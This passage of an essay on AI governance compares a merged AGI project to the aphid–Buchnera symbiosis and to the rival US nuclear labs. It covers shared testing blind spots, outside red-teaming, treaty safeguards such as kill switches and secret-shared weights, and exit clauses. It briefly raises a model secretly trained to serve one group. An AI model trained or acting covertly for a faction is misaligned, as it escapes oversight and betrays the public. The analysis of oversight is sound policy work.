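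The comparison is weaker for selection. A company with unreliable models can lose customers to its rivals today, whereas a government might keep paying for its only project, although foreign competition and budget reviews would remain. Rainey also notes that businesses vary and compete but do not ordinarily reproduce in the evolutionary sense. Customers, investors and managers decide which practices survive, and unlike natural selection, they can act on a problem they expect but have not yet seen.

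AI might make companies more like organisms in this respect. Rainey suggests that if an AI system held a company's routines and knowledge, the owners could copy that system into new organisations that resembled the old one. Market competition would then act on something closer to inherited traits.

Having few lineages exposes Buchnera to bad luck, but in a merged developer the danger comes mainly from deliberate decisions. If several companies train their models separately, a bad training method affects only one of them at first. In a single project, managers may apply it to every model within weeks. Unlike a bacterium, which can't choose the size of its population, managers can also decide to keep several teams working on different approaches.

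How much a merged developer exchanged with outsiders would depend mostly on how secretive it was. A non-profit laboratory that published its research and hired from universities would not resemble Buchnera. A project that guarded its models as military secrets would be closer, because its staff could discuss much of their work only with each other. But its staff could still read what outsiders published, and the project could recruit new people.

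The most worrying parallel is the loss of repair genes, where the harm also comes later. A project that closed an independent test team would save money at once and might release several models before a missed flaw caused trouble. By then its managers might have concluded that the team had never been necessary.

Both sides would be locked in. The developer would have given up the staff, chips and models it needed to leave, and a government that had merged every leading developer would have no other to turn to. This dependence would be weaker than that between aphid and Buchnera, because both sides could rebuild what they lacked with enough time and money.

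### Where the comparison fails

The most important difference is that a developer can plan ahead. It can keep a team or a set of records for an emergency that may never happen, whereas Buchnera's ancestors could not keep a gene just because it might be useful in a million years. Planning ahead only helps if somebody is willing to pay for the team or the records, and the Fogbank case shows that even a government with nuclear weapons can neglect a skill it will need again.

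A developer can also store an exact copy of a model's weights and return to it years later, whereas Buchnera cannot recover a deleted gene. Know-how is harder to store, as engineers discovered when they tried to make Fogbank from the old instructions. A member might therefore leave a merged project with a working model but without the people who could improve it or explain its faults.

An organisation's mistakes also differ from mutations, which occur regardless of whether they help or harm. Mistakes in a company often have a common cause, such as a deadline that leads everyone to skip the same test. This makes them easier to understand and correct than random damage, but it also means that many people can make the same mistake at once, so adding more people does not reliably solve the problem.

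The timescales differ too much for rates from biology to serve as forecasts. Buchnera now takes millions of years to lose a gene, while Inflection lost most of its staff in a single month. The amoebae that came to need their bacteria within weeks are a better parallel, and they probably became dependent without losing any genes. A merged developer could likewise become dependent through new habits long before it had forgotten how to work alone, and it could then still recover fairly easily.

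The biology is therefore most useful as a checklist of conditions under which a partnership can lose abilities without anyone noticing. It cannot show how likely such a loss is in a company or how long it would take.

### Shared blind spots

A simple calculation shows what a merger could do to testing. Suppose three teams examine a model, and each has a probability p of finding a given serious flaw. If the teams work independently, the chance that at least one of them finds it is

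1 − (1 − p)³

With p at 0.6, this is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 percent.

Now suppose that the three teams use the same methods, and that these methods cannot reveal 30 percent of serious flaws. Call this share b. Let q be each team's chance of finding a flaw that the methods can reveal. The chance that at least one team finds a flaw becomes

(1 − b) × (1 − (1 − q)³)

If q is 0.857, each team still finds 60 percent of all flaws by itself (0.7 × 0.857), so each looks as good as before. Together they find only about 70 percent. Adding more teams of the same kind would hardly help, because none of them can find the remaining 30 percent.

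| Who tests the model | Share of serious flaws found |
|---|---|
| One team | 60 percent |
| Three teams with the same blind spot | 70 percent |
| Two of those teams and an outsider who finds 30 percent of flaws | 78 percent |
| Two of those teams and an outsider who finds 60 percent of flaws | 87 percent |
| Three independent teams | 94 percent |

The third row is the most surprising. Adding an outsider who is only half as good as the project's own teams helps more than adding a third team of insiders, as long as the outsider's methods are unrelated to theirs.

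These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured b for AI developers. Separate companies are also not fully independent. Their researchers read the same papers and move between the same employers, and some flaws are hard for anyone to find, so the true figure for three companies would be below 94 percent. The loss from a merger depends on how different the companies' tests were beforehand.

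*Multipolar AI is Underrated* makes a related argument, without numbers, that a single organisation would usput less effort into red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) than a whole industry would. It adds that the public often finds problems in released models that the developers' own testers missed. The essay also lists dangers of having many developers, including the spread of tools for biological and computer attacks, so adding testers increases these dangers if each tester also builds powerful AI.

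### Dependence as a safeguard

Some people would regard a developer's dependence as the main benefit of a merger. A developer that cannot train models alone cannot leave the project to race ahead of the others, or use the threat of leaving to get a safety rule dropped.

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty that would create this kind of dependence. The United States and eight other founding countries would agree to prohibit the largest training runs outside the project unless the project approved them. The aim is to give the project at least a temporary monopoly, so that it could slow down or pause for a few months at a dangerous stage without a rival overtaking it.

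Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. Leaders of every founding member would have access to a switch that could shut down the data centres. The project would also encrypt the models' weights and divide them among the members. The note suggests secret sharing as one method, which splits a key into pieces so that a set number of them can rebuild it but any fewer reveal nothing. If the nine founders held one piece each and the project required six, no country could take the model and leave, even with four allies.

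Forethought describes the proposal as work in progress. Its author has since become more doubtful that an international project is desirable, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might be enough to make AI safe. The author also concedes that the United States might refuse to let other countries shut down its data centres.

The case for dependence is strong if racing between AI developers is the main danger, but the biology suggests a possible drawback. Strict inheritance restrains selfish bacteria and also protects damaged ones from healthier competitors. Similarly, a merger could stop developers from gaining an advantage by neglecting safety, but it would also remove the separate developers whose different methods might expose a shared mistake.

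The trade-off may be worse for AI than for aphids. Selection among very many aphids keeps their partnership with Buchnera working, whereas an integrated project might have one foreign rival or none. If the project deteriorated, few others could replace it, and a serious failure could do great harm before it was replaced.

A merger may not end the race, because teams within one organisation can still compete, as Hadshar and Davidson point out in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They also note that rivalry sometimes improves safety, because companies examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. With a single project, fewer outsiders would have both the skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing, such as a model secretly trained to serve one group.

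Separating the abilities that make up standalone capacity could soften the trade-off. A developer needs a great deal of computing power to race, but much less to test a model or investigate a fault. An integrated project could therefore control the largest training runs while leaving several groups with enough computing power to test and criticise its models independently, but not enough to race.

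The separation would not be perfect. People who never train a large model may lose the understanding they need to test one, and a group that understands a model well enough to repair it may be almost able to build its own. How much independence a project can safely allow depends on whether its designers worry more about a breakaway developer or about an error that everyone in the project has missed.

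### Rival laboratories under one government

In 1952 the United States added a second laboratory to its secret nuclear weapons program, at Livermore, California, to compete with Los Alamos. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) gives two main reasons. Edward Teller and others thought Los Alamos was doing too little to develop a hydrogen bomb, and a second laboratory would reduce the risk that all the designers had the same blind spots.

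Livermore was told to work on designs that differed from those at Los Alamos. Its first few designs failed in tests in 1953 and 1954, but it began to succeed by 1955. The two laboratories held more than 50 formal design competitions during the Cold War. They also sometimes corrected each other. For example, Livermore had begun preliminary tests of an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear bomb when Los Alamos showed that the idea would not work.

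Checking became more important after 1992, when the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons by exploding them. The laboratories now rely on computer simulations, and they use different programs and physical models, including different equations for how plutonium behaves under pressure. Both have more confidence in their results when they agree, and look for the reason when they don't. The National Academies describe a long disagreement about plutonium that ended with both laboratories understanding it better.

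This arrangement suggests that one authority can own a project without forcing everyone in it to think alike. The evidence is expert judgement rather than measurement, because nobody can rerun the Cold War with a single American laboratory. The study committee also looked for problems that reviewers had missed and found no clear example. That is only mildly reassuring, since a flaw might never be found in a weapon that nobody detonates.

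The rivalry also had the side effect of making warheads small and light enough for the military to put on submarine missiles. Two AI laboratories inside one project might similarly compete to build more capable models, which would restore part of the race that the merger was supposed to end.

A project could avoid some of this by having its teams compete at finding faults. Since about 2008, the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore have each asked a team at the other laboratory to assess the weapons that the director's own laboratory is responsible for. The team uses its own simulations and reports directly to the director who asked, and no funding depends on the result. Some current and former directors told the committee that the process works partly because it has no winner or loser.

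A competition to design a replacement warhead went much worse. Each team criticised the other's design at a large meeting attended by officials from the Department of Defense and the agency that oversees the laboratories. The criticism improved both designs, but the National Academies found that it also caused resentment that remained in 2015. Congress then cancelled the programme before either team built a prototype.

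The National Academies judged that the benefits of keeping two independent teams probably outweigh the extra cost, but did not estimate either. In 1996 and 1997, two separate teams each carried out a full review of the W76, the warhead that later needed new Fogbank. The laboratories did not repeat this kind of review and instead did smaller ones that seemed less cumbersome.

A second team also needs enough real work to maintain its expertise. Sandia, the laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of nuclear weapons, has sometimes moved work from its main site in New Mexico to its smaller California site because the California staff did not have enough to keep up their skills. Market competition would have closed a team with too little to do. A project that wants a second opinion has to protect the people who give it, much as selection among aphids preserves Buchnera genes that do not benefit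 Buchnera itself.

In an AI project, the two teams would need different training methods and tests as well as different managers. If both started from the same model and used the same safety tests, the second team would add little, as in the example with the shared blind spot.

### Exchanging staff and inviting outsiders

Moving people between teams can spread good ideas, much as recombination spreads sound genes. The studies of inventors from acquired companies who worked closely with the buyer's researchers partly support this.

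But exchange is useful only while the teams still differ. The National Academies report a concern that Los Alamos and Livermore are becoming too similar, because many staff and managers move between them and the government encourages them to share computer programs. An AI project would probably do better with occasional exchanges than with constant ones. The route-finding experiment by Bernstein, Shore and Lazer also suggests this, though it involved only small groups and a puzzle. The teams could compare findings through short visits and shared test results, but keep their programs and training data separate so that their methods stay distinct.

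People from outside the project can notice what both teams have missed. Sandia's staff overlooked a mathematical error in a safety system during several internal reviews, and an employee of Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment who had no experience with complete weapons systems found it. Another outsider, who knew about nuclear fuel but not weapons, suggested a better way to study how plutonium ages, and both American design laboratories adopted it.

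These examples fit the calculation in which a weaker outsider adds more than another expert insider. But the laboratories chose which cases to present, so the examples do not show how often outsiders succeed. The National Academies nevertheless concluded that if all the reviewers are insiders, they may be too close to a programme to notice subtle weaknesses.

Outside review takes a lot of time. Each of the three nuclear laboratories takes part in about 800 weapons-related reviews a year, roughly half of which include people from other institutions. Outsiders need time to learn about the work, and in a secret project each of them is also a security risk. Oversight can also do harm. According to Lab Manager, a National Research Council committee found that intrusive government supervision had broken down trust with the nuclear laboratories and threatened the quality of their research.

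Finding a fault also doesn't ensure that anyone fixes it. Reviewers of nuclear weapons sometimes recommended changes that the Air Force or Navy did not make, perhaps because of cost. Outside evaluators of an AI project would have little effect if its managers could ignore them without explanation. Requiring the project to answer each serious finding in writing before it releases a model would add little work. Letting evaluators stop a release would be a stronger check, but a mistaken evaluator could then cause a long delay.

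### Testing whether a developer could work alone

An organisation can keep its staff and records and still lose an ability it no longer uses. American nuclear laboratories have not designed a new warhead from start to finish since 1992. The National Academies warned in 2015 that in about a decade there would be no scientists left with hands-on experience of designing and testing weapons, and that this experience would be hard to recover.

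Design studies on paper did not solve the problem, because designers never learned whether anyone could build their designs. The committee recommended regular competitions in which the teams would design and build prototypes and test them without a nuclear explosion. The prototypes would never enter the arsenal. Biologists learned a similar lesson when their first design for a cell that could grow alone looked complete but produced no living cell.

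An AI project could run the same kind of exercise. Once a year, for example, each team could train a small model from scratch using only its own staff and software and an agreed number of chips. Outsiders would plant a flaw in the training data and see whether the team could find and fix it. The exercise would show which tasks a team could no longer do without the rest of the project, while there was still time to hire or retrain people.

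The exercise would take computing power from the project's main models, and staff might see it as a distraction. A small model might also be a poor substitute for a large one, since some problems appear only at full scale. A more basic drawback, for those who want developers to remain dependent, is that a team that practises working alone is better prepared to break away. Limiting the size of the practice model would reduce that risk but also make the test less informative.

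### Agreements that expire

A merger could also have an end date. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes the satellite organisation Intelsat as a model for AI, and describes how it began under interim agreements. The United States and its partners signed these in 1964 and promised to negotiate permanent ones later. The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes, but important decisions also needed the support of members holding another 12.5 percent.

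The permanent agreements took effect in 1973. They limited the United States to 40 percent of the votes and took management of the system away from COMSAT, the American company that had run it from the start. They also made it easier for members to set up regional satellite systems, which the interim agreements had ruled out. Intelsat faced growing competition from the 1970s, including from undersea fibre-optic cables by the 1990s, and its members privatised it in 2001.

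Intelsat's members could adapt to these changes partly because they had kept most of their own abilities. They could own and operate the satellite ground stations, and they had free access to the system's inventions and technical data. COMSAT bought the technology from outside companies that competed for contracts. An AI project could likewise hire several developers that remained separate companies instead of absorbing their staff. It would then be more like an aphid with optional bacteria, which it can survive losing, than one that depends on Buchnera.

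Competition for contracts does not guarantee variety. If one developer won every contract for several years, the others might dismiss the teams they needed to compete, and the project would depend on a single supplier. Paying a second developer to keep working would prevent this, at some extra cost. Forethought's draft treaty lets the project hire either one company or several.

There are also good reasons to doubt that Intelsat's terms would suit AI. The most sensitive military communications went through separate systems, so members could share Intelsat's technology with less risk. Advanced AI would have far more military uses. The United States also accepted a future loss of influence because everyone expected its technological lead to shrink. Forethought acknowledges that the United States might refuse such a bargain if it expected its lead in AI to grow.

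Forethought's draft treaty copies the interim stage. Members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of the development of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But a deadline for new negotiations does not by itself let anyone leave. A country with no team or computing power of its own, and only a useless fragment of the model, would have to accept almost any terms the others offered.

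A useful exit clause would therefore have to say what a departing member receives, which might include a share of the chips, a copy of the technical records and the right to rehire its former staff. It is harder to decide whether the member should also receive a working model, because having one would give it the means to race. As a compromise, the clause could let it leave with everything it needs to test and run existing models, but require the other members' consent before it trains a more powerful one.

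Such clauses are only as strong as the institutions that enforce them. Hadshar and Davidson make this point about all checks inside a single project, because its leaders choose to keep them and can later abandon them. A company with competitors, by contrast, has to satisfy its customers whether it wants to or not. Regular practice at working alone would help keep an exit clause credible, since a member that had just trained and repaired a model by itself would know it could leave.
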